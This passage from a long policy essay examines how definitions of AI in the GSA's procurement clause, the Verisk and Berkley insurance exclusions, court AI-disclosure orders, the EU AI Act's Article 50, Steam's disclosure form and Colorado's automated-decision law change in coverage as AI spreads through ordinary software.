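| Final clause | Outside, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise | Covered, if government data goes through the assistant |

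The final version answers the consultant's question better than either draft, because her firm needs to know only whether the government will receive or use the tool. Unlike the White House purchasing memorandum, it also protects draft documents that agency staff give to a word processor's AI assistant. GSA achieved this by dropping the assumption that common products are harmless.

But it leaves another gap. The clause doesn't protect the repair records that the consultant pasted into her assistant, though it would protect the same records if an agency employee had pasted them into the same assistant. Only other confidentiality terms in her contract, if it has any, could protect them.

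"Material feature" is also hardly more precise than "incidental". The named products give officials a starting point, and a chatbot is clearly covered. An accounting package that uses an LLM to suggest labels for expenses is harder to classify, because the suggestions are useful but few people would buy the package for them. It is also unclear whether "material feature" limits only "similar systems" or the whole list. If it limits the whole list, a word processor whose assistant does very little could still fall outside.

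PSC (2026), another contractors' group, had asked GSA in August to phase in the clause and clarify its scope. The final text addresses much of the request about scope. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, still saw several parts that could keep companies out of the government market.

### Insurance policies that exclude AI

Meeting the definition of AI adds duties under the GSA clause, but it can remove protection under an insurance policy. Insurers have begun to put definitions of AI in *exclusions*, the clauses that list the losses a policy won't pay for. A definition that is too broad then leaves a business without cover for ordinary accidents.

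Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms written by Verisk, an insurance data company. In January 2026 Verisk made available optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability insurance. This basic policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property, or harms someone through what it publishes, for instance by libel. One exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for all three kinds of harm when they arise out of generative AI. Another, CG 40 48, removes it only for harms such as libel. Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or computer code.

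W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefit plans. Its definition of AI closely follows the OECD's, so it isn't limited to software that creates content. The exclusion applies to losses connected with the actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI by anyone, including people outside the insured company. Berkley's list of examples includes a company's failure to notice that someone else made a document with AI.

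The two exclusions belong to different kinds of policy. To compare them, suppose the consultant had a single policy covering all her liabilities, first with one exclusion and then with the other.

| What leads to the claim | Verisk's wording | Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A client trips over a cable in her office | Pays | Pays |
| She types a wrong figure into a report that a trained grammar checker has corrected | Probably pays | Disputable |
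| A regression model that her firm fitted to repair records underestimates costs | Probably pays | Probably doesn't pay |
| Her assistant invents a false accusation against a garage, and she leaves it in | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| She relies on a forged invoice that a fraudster wrote with a chatbot | Disputable | Doesn't pay |

Verisk's wording is narrower mainly because it leaves out software that only predicts or classifies. Berkley's also differs by expressly including AI used by strangers, which matters as much. A consultant who never uses AI could therefore lose cover because a fraudster used it.

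Neither wording exempts common commercial products or includes a second test like the one that limits the EU's AI Act. The scope of the Berkley exclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the OECD's broad wording.

### What cover remains when every business uses AI

If all office software contains AI, the definition no longer distinguishes one insured business from another. The exclusion is then limited only by the link it requires between the AI and the loss, which Verisk words as "arising out of". Courts in California and other states have read that phrase to require only a slight causal connection, which would widen the exclusion. But US courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve doubts against the insurer that wrote them.

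A rough calculation shows how much depends on the link. Set aside accidents like the tripping client, and let *a* be the share of claims that come from work in which AI had some part. Let *c* be the share of those claims that a court would attribute to the AI. The share of claims that the policy still pays is then

1 − *ac*.

While AI is rare, the definition protects most businesses. With *a* at 10%, the policy pays 91% of claims even if courts are strict and *c* is 90%. Once AI has some part in all the work, *a* is 100%, and the policy pays 10% of claims if *c* is 90% and 70% if *c* is 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show that as AI spreads, whether the policy is worth buying comes to depend on a question about causation that hardly mattered before.

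It is also hard to establish whether the AI caused an error. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, but a finished report doesn't show which sentences the assistant wrote. If the consultant asked for a draft, rewrote half of it and introduced a wrong figure while rewriting, the AI was involved but didn't cause the error. The same wrong figure could appear because the assistant summarized her notes badly and led her to misread them, in which case the AI did cause the error.

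Some US courts refuse to enforce exclusions that make coverage illusory, meaning that the customer pays a premium and gets practically nothing in return. This would help policyholders only in extreme cases, because a policy that no longer covers a firm's main work still has some value if it pays when a client trips and is hurt.

Businesses can buy back some of this cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and specialist policies for AI errors reached the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. These policies suit a company that sells or runs an identifiable model. A consultant whose AI came with an office software subscription might struggle to tell an underwriter what she wants to insure.

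### The insurers' reasons

Insurers are cautious about AI mainly because they have few past claims on which to base prices, they often can't tell why a model produced an error, and one faulty model can cause losses for many customers at once. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said in its filing that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology likely to lead to more claims over time, but told the newspaper that it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

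The most serious of these reasons is the danger of many simultaneous losses. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI error that costs $100,000. The insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the yearly total will rarely differ from that average by more than about $2 million, so the insurer can set a premium. If every customer uses the same assistant and one flaw hits them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but on average 99 years out of 100 would have no claims and one would have $1 billion in claims. The insurer could go bankrupt in that year even if it had calculated the average correctly.

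This risk comes from sharing software, whether or not the software is AI. Embedded AI makes it worse, because a few vendors can change the software in millions of offices with a single update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and the fault had nothing to do with generative AI. Berkley's definition would include a regression model that one firm fitted to its own records and nobody else uses, even though an error in that model can't cause 10,000 claims.

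The argument therefore supports Verisk's narrower definition more than Berkley's, because most businesses that use generative AI rely on models from a handful of developers. It gives even stronger support to a cap on total payouts from one shared failure, which would address the billion-dollar year directly and leave the consultant covered for her isolated mistakes.

Insurers lack the past claims they need to price AI losses, which is a good reason to exclude those losses now. That reason will weaken as claims accumulate, but if insurers exclude AI losses everywhere, they will have fewer claims to use for pricing.

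### Film and television contracts

Hollywood unions and studios wrote narrower definitions of AI in 2023, after strikes in which AI was a central issue. The Writers Guild of America wanted to stop studios from using chatbots to replace writers or reduce their pay. Its members did not object to the software that had been used for decades to make digital monsters.

The writers' agreement applies to generative AI, which it describes as a subset of AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. It names ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. It excludes "traditional AI", such as the technologies used in computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and programs that perform operational or analytical functions.

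Without that last part, a broad definition would have covered a lot of old film technology. The software that produced the battle scenes in *The Lord of the Rings* in the early 2000s gave each digital soldier its own rules for reacting to the soldiers nearby. It posed no threat to screenwriters, but it might well count as AI under the OECD's definition.

The exclusion shares a weakness with GSA's June draft, because "traditional" describes how familiar a technology is, and effects studios now use generative models too. The writers' agreement still handles this better than an exclusion for common products would, because it excludes kinds of technology rather than whole programs. An image generator doesn't become traditional AI just because someone adds it to an old effects package. Generative material also matters under the agreement mainly where it affects a writer's work, credit or pay,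 and a disagreement over whether a digital explosion is "traditional" will seldom affect any of these.

SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, relied less on the label. Its 2023 agreement with the studios also distinguishes generative AI from older effects tools, but its rules on *digital replicas* cover copies of a performer's voice or likeness made with any digital technology. A studio that wants to put an actor's replica in a scene she never performed generally needs her consent, even if artists build the replica by hand. This rule fits better than one that depends on technique, because the actor's interest is the same either way.

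### Why contracts are easier to change than statutes

The writers' agreement was due to expire on May 1, 2026, and the performers' on June 30. Both sides therefore knew from the start when they could reopen the definitions, and revising them did not depend on a legislature finding time. A short term also makes it safe to name products. ChatGPT is a clear example for negotiators who will meet again in under three years, but it could confuse a judge applying a statute in 2045.

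The parties to a contract also know what they are worried about. The writers and the studios needed a definition for their own industry, while Congress or the European Parliament has to write one that covers hospitals, banks, spam filters and products that don't exist yet. If the two sides of a contract disagree about what a word means, they can agree on a meaning or go to an arbitrator. A legislature has to pass an amendment to change a definition, and anyone who benefits from the old wording has a reason to oppose it.

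GSA's clause had some of the same advantages. In July, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a test for deciding which records of the government's AI use deserve protection. The final clause contains a very similar test, as Will reported. Nvidia told GSA that "obligations should follow the data", and the final clause passes its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA had borrowed its troublesome wording from Congress's exclusion for common commercial products, which has not changed since 2022.

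However, easy renegotiation mostly benefits parties with bargaining power. The writers had it because they had shown the studios that they could stop production for months. A small consulting firm can't rewrite GSA's clause, which overrides the firm's own commercial terms, or the terms of the company that supplies its AI assistant. Subject to state regulation, insurers can change their wording at renewal, usually once a year, but most small businesses can only accept the new policy or look for another insurer.

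People outside the contract have even less say in how it defines AI. If the consultant's report falsely accuses a garage of fraud, the garage's owner may win in court and then find that the firm can't pay and that its policy excludes generative AI, under a definition the owner had no chance to negotiate.

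## Duties to disclose that AI was used

The garage's owner might at least have wanted to know that software wrote the accusation. Disclosure rules are meant to give readers that information by requiring people who use AI in a document, a picture or a game to say so. (Notices that companies owe to people affected by automated decisions are triggered by the decision, so they raise different problems.) The duty to disclose often falls on one person, such as the lawyer who signs a brief, and she can't answer correctly unless she knows whether her tools use AI.

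### When almost everyone has to answer yes

Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs a month, and 20 of them cite cases that a chatbot invented. The judge can't check every citation, so she orders lawyers to disclose any use of AI. If lawyers used AI for 200 of the briefs, including all 20 bad ones, disclosure narrows her search to those 200, and one in ten of them will contain a fake case.

Then the makers of word processors and research databases add AI to their products, and 990 of the 1,000 briefs carry the disclosure. About 2.02% of the disclosed briefs now contain a fake case, compared with 2% of all briefs. If *r* is the share of briefs with fake cases, *a* is the share that disclose AI, and every fake is in a disclosed brief, the rate among disclosed briefs is

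*r* / *a*.

As *a* approaches 1, this falls to *r*, the rate the judge would face without any disclosures. The judge then learns almost nothing from the disclosures, even though every lawyer has told the truth.

An exemption for ordinary assistance brings *a* back down, but the person making the disclosure usually has to decide what is ordinary. Lawyers who let a word processor rewrite three sentences will disagree about whether that is spell-checking or drafting. A brief with no disclosure could therefore mean that the lawyer used no AI, or that she used some and considered it ordinary.

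### The wording of the court orders

US judges started writing these rules after a New York lawyer filed a brief containing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge in that case, *Mata v. Avianca*, imposed a $5,000 sanction (Paykin, 2026, *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*). Within two weeks of the first press report in May 2023, four federal judges had issued standing orders, which are instructions for every case before a particular judge.

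The table compares those four with a Colorado order from 2025. The last column shows how each one, judged only by its wording, would apply to a lawyer who clicks a button in her word processor to have a generative model reword one sentence.

| Judge | What triggers the duty | Does the reworded sentence count? |
|---|---|---|
| Starr, Texas, 2023 | Language "drafted by generative artificial intelligence" | Arguable |
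| Baylson, Pennsylvania, 2023 | AI "used in any way in the filing" | Yes |
| Fuentes, Illinois, 2023 | Using a generative tool "to conduct legal research or to draft documents" | Probably |
| Vaden, Court of International Trade, 2023 | Text drafted with generative AI "on the basis of natural language prompts" | Probably not, because she typed no prompt |
| Wang, Colorado, 2025 | Every filing, with a statement of the "use, or non-use" of generative AI | She must file a statement, but it is arguable which one |

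Judge Vaden's test is the easiest for a lawyer to apply, since people generally know whether they have typed an instruction to a chatbot. But it treats the same rewording differently depending on whether the lawyer clicked "rewrite" or typed it as an instruction.

The orders also differ in what a lawyer must do. Judge Starr required lawyers to certify that a person would check any generated language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Judge Vaden was worried about confidential business information, so he required lawyers to identify the program and the passages it drafted, and to certify that no such information had leaked.

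### The objection from Grossman, Grimm and Brown

A few months later, a law professor, a retired federal judge and a computer scientist argued in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* that judges should stop issuing such orders (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023). They asked whether a lawyer has to disclose polishing her prose with Grammarly, a writing assistant, or using a legal database that relies on AI to understand plain-English searches. Those searches carry no risk of inventing a case. They also predicted that most search engines and word processors would soon contain language models.

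That prediction was right, and part of the problem already existed. According to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*, AI has helped rank the search results in Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases, for decades. A lawyer could therefore break an order like Judge Baylson's without knowing that she had used AI.

Grossman, Grimm and Brown's other main argument was that the orders are redundant. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a court paper already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts, and a judge can punish them if they didn't. They doubted that one judge's order would deter a lawyer whom Rule 11 didn't. They also worried that disclosure could reveal a lawyer's strategy and discourage the use of tools that help people who can't afford a lawyer. They preferred public warnings, or court-wide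 rules adopted after public comment, though they saw no problem with asking people without lawyers whether they had AI help.

The duty to check court filings already existed, but it didn't keep AI fabrications out of them. Paykin cites a database that had identified more than 1,394 cases worldwide in which filings contained such fabrications. Many disclosure orders were also in force while those cases accumulated, so the total doesn't suggest that the orders worked either. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the database's creator, Damien Charlotin, found fewer cases in 2026 and attributes the decline to greater awareness and better models.

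### Exemptions for everyday tools

Some courts list everyday tools that their AI rules don't cover. The federal court for western North Carolina prohibits AI in research for filings but exempts AI "embedded" in four named research services, including Westlaw and Lexis, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Judge Boyko's ban in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio doesn't apply to information from legal search engines or from Google and Bing (*Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*). Another Ohio judge, Newman, also makes an exception for Microsoft's office products, according to Yeary's (2026) survey of these orders for lawyers.

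A list of exempt products is easy to follow, but it also exempts whatever vendors add to those products. A lawyer who has Copilot draft her argument in Word can cite Judge Newman's exception, while a colleague who uses ChatGPT has broken the judge's ban, even though both products have run on OpenAI's models. Westlaw and Lexis now sell tools that write legal analysis as well as find cases, and the North Carolina exemption seems to cover those tools too.

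The state court for Miami-Dade County tried to base the duty on what a tool does. From January 2026 it required lawyers to add a statement that began "Generative artificial intelligence was used in the preparation of this filing." One of its judges explained in Benjamin, *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, that lawyers had to disclose tools that create new content, but not tools that only check or reformat existing content. Ordinary Grammarly and Word's spell check were therefore exempt, but Copilot and Grammarly's generative features had to be disclosed "when engaged". The rule also covered Lexis+ AI, so a Miami lawyer had to disclose a product that a lawyer in North Carolina could apparently use freely.

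This distinction works better than a list of products because it applies to the feature a lawyer used rather than the whole package. It still gives no clear answer for the reworded sentence, which is new text with the same meaning. Benjamin's own article ends by disclosing that he prepared it with generative AI and checked it. A reader can't tell from that disclosure whether a model wrote the whole article or tidied a few paragraphs.

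An opposing party can also use a missing disclosure to challenge a filing. In 2025 two people without a lawyer used AI to translate parts of an urgent motion against the State Department, and the government asked the North Carolina court to strike the motion because it lacked the AI certificate. Judge Bell refused. According to Ropes & Gray, he explained that the certificate was there to protect the court from false citations, and not for use "as a sword" against otherwise valid filings. His decision was sensible, but the government's reading of the rule was not absurd.

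### From disclosing AI to checking citations

Several courts have since moved toward rules that don't depend on whether anyone used AI. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided in 2024 not to require a certificate, but warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. Judge Fuentes withdrew his order because he found it slightly burdensome and no longer necessary, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

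Florida went furthest. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) changed the rules so that anyone who signs a court paper represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A judge can impose sanctions if that is untrue. The court also barred local courts from requiring their own AI disclosures, which ended Miami-Dade's rule after five months.

The Florida rule covers a lawyer who copies a bad citation from an old brief as well as one who gets it from a chatbot, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether Grammarly is AI. But its new wording mentions only legal authorities, while the Miami-Dade statement had also certified that the lawyer checked every factual assertion. An older line in the Florida rule requires "good grounds" for the document, which is a vaguer requirement.

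New York adopted a similar rule, Part 161, in June 2026. It requires lawyers who use AI to make sure that their papers contain no fabricated material, but it doesn't require them to disclose that they used it. The definition of AI in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) begins like the one in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The definition matters little, because a lawyer who misjudges whether her software is AI is still forbidden to cite a fabricated case.

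The definition would matter much more under a New York bill, A.8546, which would require a separate affidavit with every paper "drafted with the assistance of generative artificial intelligence". The bill's definition closely follows the Pentagon's in section 238(g), which covers far more than generative AI. Paykin, who opposes the bill, argues that it would reach Word's grammar suggestions, phone keyboards and the software that makes a scanned exhibit searchable. A careful lawyer would therefore attach an affidavit to everything. The bill also has no penalty for leaving the affidavit out, as Paykin points out, so a careless lawyer who never attached one would risk little.

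Paykin also writes that most federal judges who issued early AI orders have since withdrawn them, narrowed them or let them lapse. This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. The National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that hundreds of state and federal judges had issued or amended AI orders or guidance by November 2025. Courts also keep adding new duties. A bankruptcy court in San Diego introduced a disclosure form in January 2026, and WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that a court near Atlanta began requiring AI disclaimers in October.

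The newest federal rule is closer to Florida's approach. From the start of 2027, the appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. Henderson describes it as a rule for filings that use AI, but a certificate covering all citations works just as well when the filer doesn't know whether she used AI.

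### The case for asking everyone

A broad duty has advantages. A lawyer who must disclose every use of AI doesn't have to judge whether a feature is ordinary, and she can't use an exemption to hide an embarrassing use. The reader then decides which uses matter. The statement is also short, usually a sentence or two, and courts already make lawyers certify many routine facts, such as a brief's word count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) made the word-count comparison after Judge Wang rejected a claim that her order violated free speech.

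A North Carolina case from August 2026 shows the danger of relying on the user's judgment. In *Smith v. Polk Co.*, a lawyer had filed papers with fabricated quotations and forgotten the court's AI certificate. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) quotes her explanation that she "has AI embedded in her practice" but that her program "cannot hallucinate". She never named the program, so the court couldn't test this. A duty to name every AI tool would have given the judge a starting point for checking her claim.

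Still, her main failure was that neither she nor a paralegal had checked the quotations. She had relied on a Lexis program to review the citations, but the court's order required a person to do it. In a Connecticut case the same month, a lawyer readily admitted using three AI tools. He had confirmed that every case existed but hadn't properly checked the quotations or page numbers. Berman reports that the judge counted his candor in his favor but still fined him $3,500.

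Broad rules are also less simple than they look. Judge Wang's order requires a statement with every brief, so lawyers don't have to decide whether to file one. But they still have to decide whether accepting a grammar suggestion means that AI "was used to draft this filing". A rule like Judge Baylson's settles that question, but a lawyer can comply only if she knows which of her tools contain AI. If she isn't sure, the safe answer is yes, and if every unsure lawyer gives that answer, the court is back to 990 disclosures out of 1,000.

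### Article 50 and "standard editing"

The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by putting one of its disclosure duties on software makers. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. This duty doesn't require a person who uses the assistant in her word processor to report anything, or even to know that it is AI.

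Providers are exempt where their systems "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or "do not substantially alter the input data" that the user supplied, "or the semantics thereof". Correcting the spelling in a job advertisement clearly qualifies. Other cases are harder because a small edit can completely change the meaning. If a press officer writes "the water is safe to drink after boiling" and the assistant shortens it to "the water is safe to drink", the edit reverses the warning. Grossman, Grimm and Brown made the same point about legal text, where deleting "only" can change the law without making the sentence read any worse.

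A translation replaces every word but keeps the meaning. It is exempt from the marking duty if preserving the meaning is enough, but not if the input must also stay largely unchanged. The wording supports either reading. A provider whose assistant corrects, shortens and translates text may therefore have to mark only some of its output, or mark everything to be safe.

Article 50(4) separately requires people and companies that use AI to disclose deepfakes (realistic but false images, audio or video). They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice' to help label content* (Agence Europe, 2026) seems to apply this exception to deepfakes too, but in the Act it covers only text.

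Like Florida's rule, this exception depends on whether a responsible person checked the text. An editor who has read an AI-written article doesn't have to argue that the AI's contribution was minor. But readers can't assume that a human wrote an unlabeled article, and it is still unsettled how carefully the editor must read it.

On June 10, less than two months before these duties were due to apply on August 2, the European Commission published a code of practice with practical steps for meeting them (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drew up the code (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). It is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*,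 2026). A provider that follows the code's methods can still lose a dispute over "standard editing", because only the courts can settle what the Act exempts.

Marking also has a technical weakness, especially for text. Someone can remove a hidden mark by asking a model that adds no marks to paraphrase the passage, as Grossman, Grimm and Brown explained in 2023. Marks are therefore more useful for tracing content that nobody has tried to disguise.

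### How Steam narrowed its question

Steam, the largest online store for PC games, asks developers about their use of AI and shows customers the answers. Valve, which owns Steam, preserves the earlier wording in its guide for developers, *Content Survey*. That wording covers art, code, sound and anything else in a game that developers made "with the help of AI tools". Programmers now commonly use editors that suggest code with AI, so a large share of new games would need a disclosure under that wording.

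In January 2026 Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form. Valve acknowledged that many development environments have AI tools "built into them" and added that "efficiency gains" from such tools are "not the focus of this section", according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. Developers must now disclose AI content that appears in marketing or that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". This includes art, music, story and translated text.

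The new test is easier to apply to a picture than to code. AI-written code ships with the game, and players depend on it whenever they press a button, but they never see it. Valve evidently meant to exclude coding assistants, but the wording would be clearer if it referred to what players see and hear.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the disclosure is for. The new rule works for customers who don't want to look at generated art, but not for those who object to studios replacing artists, because a studio can plan a whole game with generated sketches, have people repaint them, and disclose nothing. Many people in the industry want the broader rule. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey* reports that 88.4% of games workers in a GamesIndustry.biz survey thought Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI. The survey doesn't show whether customers would read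 the declarations.

Some studios disclose more than Steam requires. The remake of *Tomb Raider* carried an AI notice even though its finished content was supposedly "human-crafted". *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI* describes the resulting outcry and argues that Steam's new wording didn't require the notice. Other studios will probably remember the reaction to this cautious disclosure when they fill in the form.

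### The cost of being honest

Experiments suggest that the studio's experience is typical. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged someone who had or hadn't disclosed using AI for a task, such as grading, analysis or design. People consistently trusted the discloser less. In one experiment, students trusted a professor about 16% less when the professor disclosed using AI to grade. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

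An honest user therefore benefits from disclosing only if she expects someone to find out anyway. Lawyers have another reason not to disclose, since Yeary advises them to look for weaknesses to attack in their opponents' AI certificates. The experiments compared people who disclosed with people who disclosed nothing, so they can't show how readers would react if every brief carried the same notice. The penalty might well fade, but only because readers could no longer use the notice to distinguish one brief from another.

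Few researchers disclose AI use in their papers when nobody checks. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Signs of AI writing grew about as fast in journals with policies as in those without. Of the 75,000 papers published since 2023 that the study searched in full, 76 disclosed AI use, about one in a thousand. Some researchers who did not disclose were probably hiding their AI use. Readers cannot distinguish them from others who may have followed the rules, since major publishers exempt help with grammar and style.

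## How coverage changes while the text stays the same

Valve and the Florida court changed what people must disclose by rewriting their rules. A rule's coverage can also change while its wording stays the same, for three main reasons. A vendor may change the product, a technique or product may become so familiar that it falls under an exclusion, or officials may read the same words differently or give the technology a new name.

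### An update that ends an exclusion

Drafters often exempt ordinary spreadsheets, because few people want to regulate addition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. That would include the hiring manager's formula for ranking applicants. But the act leaves out a spreadsheet if a person has to analyze what is in it and the software involves no machine learning, foundation model or large language model. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks.)

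The European Commission makes a similar exclusion in paragraph 46 of its guidelines on the AI Act. It treats standard spreadsheet software as basic data processing if it doesn't "incorporate AI enabled functionalities".

At first, both exclusions apply to the manager's spreadsheet. They stop applying once the update adds an assistant to the side pane and she asks it to rank the applicants, even though the job, the applicants and the file haven't changed.

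The assistant's ranking would probably pass the remaining tests in both places, since both laws single out hiring decisions. The case is harder if she ignores the assistant and keeps using her formula. The program still *incorporates* AI when the assistant is idle, so the EU exclusion no longer applies to it. Colorado's test is whether her spreadsheet *uses* a language model, which depends on whether "spreadsheet" means her file or the whole program.

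| The manager's spreadsheet | Colorado's exclusion | The EU guidelines' exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Her formula, in a program with no assistant | Applies, if her checking counts as human analysis | Applies |
| Her formula, with an unused assistant in the pane | Arguable | No longer fits the program |
| The assistant ranks the applicants | Ends | Ends |
| The vendor removes the assistant and she goes back to her formula | Applies again | Applies again |

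In the second row, if "spreadsheet" means the whole program, Colorado's act could cover the old formula once the exclusion ends, even though she hasn't changed it, because the act's general definition doesn't require AI. In the EU, the formula alone would still follow rules written by a person, so it would stay outside the definition of AI. It could be covered there only if the whole program counted as one AI system.

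The last row can happen too, since Microsoft withdrew its assistant from large customers' spreadsheets within months of adding it.

Her employer may not hear about the change in time. Colorado requires developers to tell their customers about "material updates", but it defines these as updates to technology that the act already covers. Read literally, the definition excludes the update that first brings an ordinary spreadsheet under the act. The requirement also applies only to developers that marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product to influence the kinds of decision that the act regulates. A company that sells a general-purpose office assistant could easily fall outside that description.

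Colorado's act also excludes calculators, databases and spell-checking, without any condition about AI. A database program is still a database after its vendor adds a model that ranks people. A court might treat the ranking feature as something else, but the employer's lawyer could point out that lawmakers attached a no-AI condition to spreadsheets and not to the other items in the same list. Adding the same model could therefore end the exclusion for a list of applicants in a spreadsheet but not for the same list in a database.

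The act repeats the spreadsheet exclusion in its list of things that are not "consequential decisions". It makes little sense there, since a spreadsheet isn't a decision. This version also requires "manual" human analysis. A formula that sorts applicants automatically may not leave enough manual work to qualify, even in a spreadsheet without an AI assistant.

### Becoming too familiar to count

People often credit the computer scientist John McCarthy with the old remark that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Chess programs, for example, were once a showcase for AI research, and the European Commission now lists one among the systems outside the definition of an AI system.

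The remark is about how people talk, but most laws contain a definition that applies regardless of everyday usage. Usage matters more when a rule doesn't define AI, or when the person who must comply never reads the definition. Half the phone owners in the Talker Research poll didn't think they used AI on their phones, and many of them would presumably give the same answer on a court's disclosure form.

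Some exclusions depend on how familiar a kind of software has become. The European Commission treats long, established use as a sign that software does only basic data processing. The US Congress exempted AI embedded in a "common commercial product", and the Hollywood writers' agreement leaves out "traditional AI". Each of these exclusions can cover more software every year without an amendment.

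A technique takes years to become established, but a product can become common in weeks if a vendor adds it to software that millions of people already have. An office assistant built on a large language model may therefore fall under the American exclusion almost as soon as it is released, while its technique is still far too new for the European one.

A product can also come under an exclusion without changing. Suppose a company writes a personnel package for one federal agency, and one of its many functions ranks job applicants with a trained model. The package is custom-made, so the 2022 Act on federal AI covers it. If the company then sells the same code to thousands of employers, the package becomes a common commercial product with some AI in it, which the Act excludes. A flaw in the ranking function could harm a few hundred applicants when only one agency used the package, but it can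 harm far more by the time the exclusion applies.

It may be reasonable to let familiar tools drop out of coverage, but only if somebody has been looking for their faults and the product is still the same. Wide use gives customers, researchers and courts time to find faults, and a regulator with a small staff should probably look at new tools first. But vendors now replace the model inside an old program with a routine update, so a product sold under the same name for twenty years may rank people with a model that is three weeks old.

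### New readings and a new name

Officials can change what a rule covers by explaining it differently. The tax agency's AI inventory is a small example, because government-wide instructions required agencies to count every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024.

In September 2026, the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are until someone amends them.

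The legal definition didn't change. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence, which covers whatever counts as artificial intelligence under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). A trained spam filter meets that definition, so the term "Super Intelligence" in federal documents now includes it.

In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. A supplier whose accounting package suggests expense labels could honestly tell a federal buyer that the package contains no super intelligence, and be wrong under the order's definition. A short explanation probably prevents most of this confusion, as it seems to have done in the Census Bureau's reworded survey.

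A company that works with several governments also has to keep track of two terms. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it, and Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites, sometimes on the same page.

The order could have a larger effect later. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), and Wiley adds that the proposal is to include possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. If Congress amended 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the coverage of documents that define AI by citing that section could change while their own text stayed the same. But Congress may not agree to this. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that it would keep the name AI except for models at or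 near actual superintelligence, which would make the new term far narrower than it is in the order.

### A thousand tools before and after AI spreads

A hypothetical example helps to compare how much the coverage of different rules changes. Suppose there are 1,000 software tools, and 100 of them steer important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. At first, 10% of those 100 tools contain AI, as do 10% of the other 900. Some years later, 90% of the tools in each group do. People still use every tool for the same purpose, and nobody has amended any rule.

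This gives 100 AI tools at the start (10 important and 90 others) and 900 at the end (90 important and 810 others). The table compares four rules. It assumes that the rule exempting common products removes half of the AI tools at the start and nine-tenths at the end, with the same share removed from the important tools as from the others.

| What the rule covers | Tools covered | Covered tools that steer important decisions | Important tools missed |
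|---|---|---|---|
| Any tool with AI | 100, then 900 | 10, then 90 | 90, then 10 |
| Tools with AI, except common products | 50, then 90 | 5, then 9 | 95, then 91 |
| Tools with AI that steer important decisions | 10, then 90 | 10, then 90 | 90, then 10 |
| Any tool that steers important decisions | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 | 0, then 0 |

Let *a* be the share of tools that contain AI, *d* the share that steer important decisions, and *x* the share of AI tools that the exemption takes out. The four rules then cover

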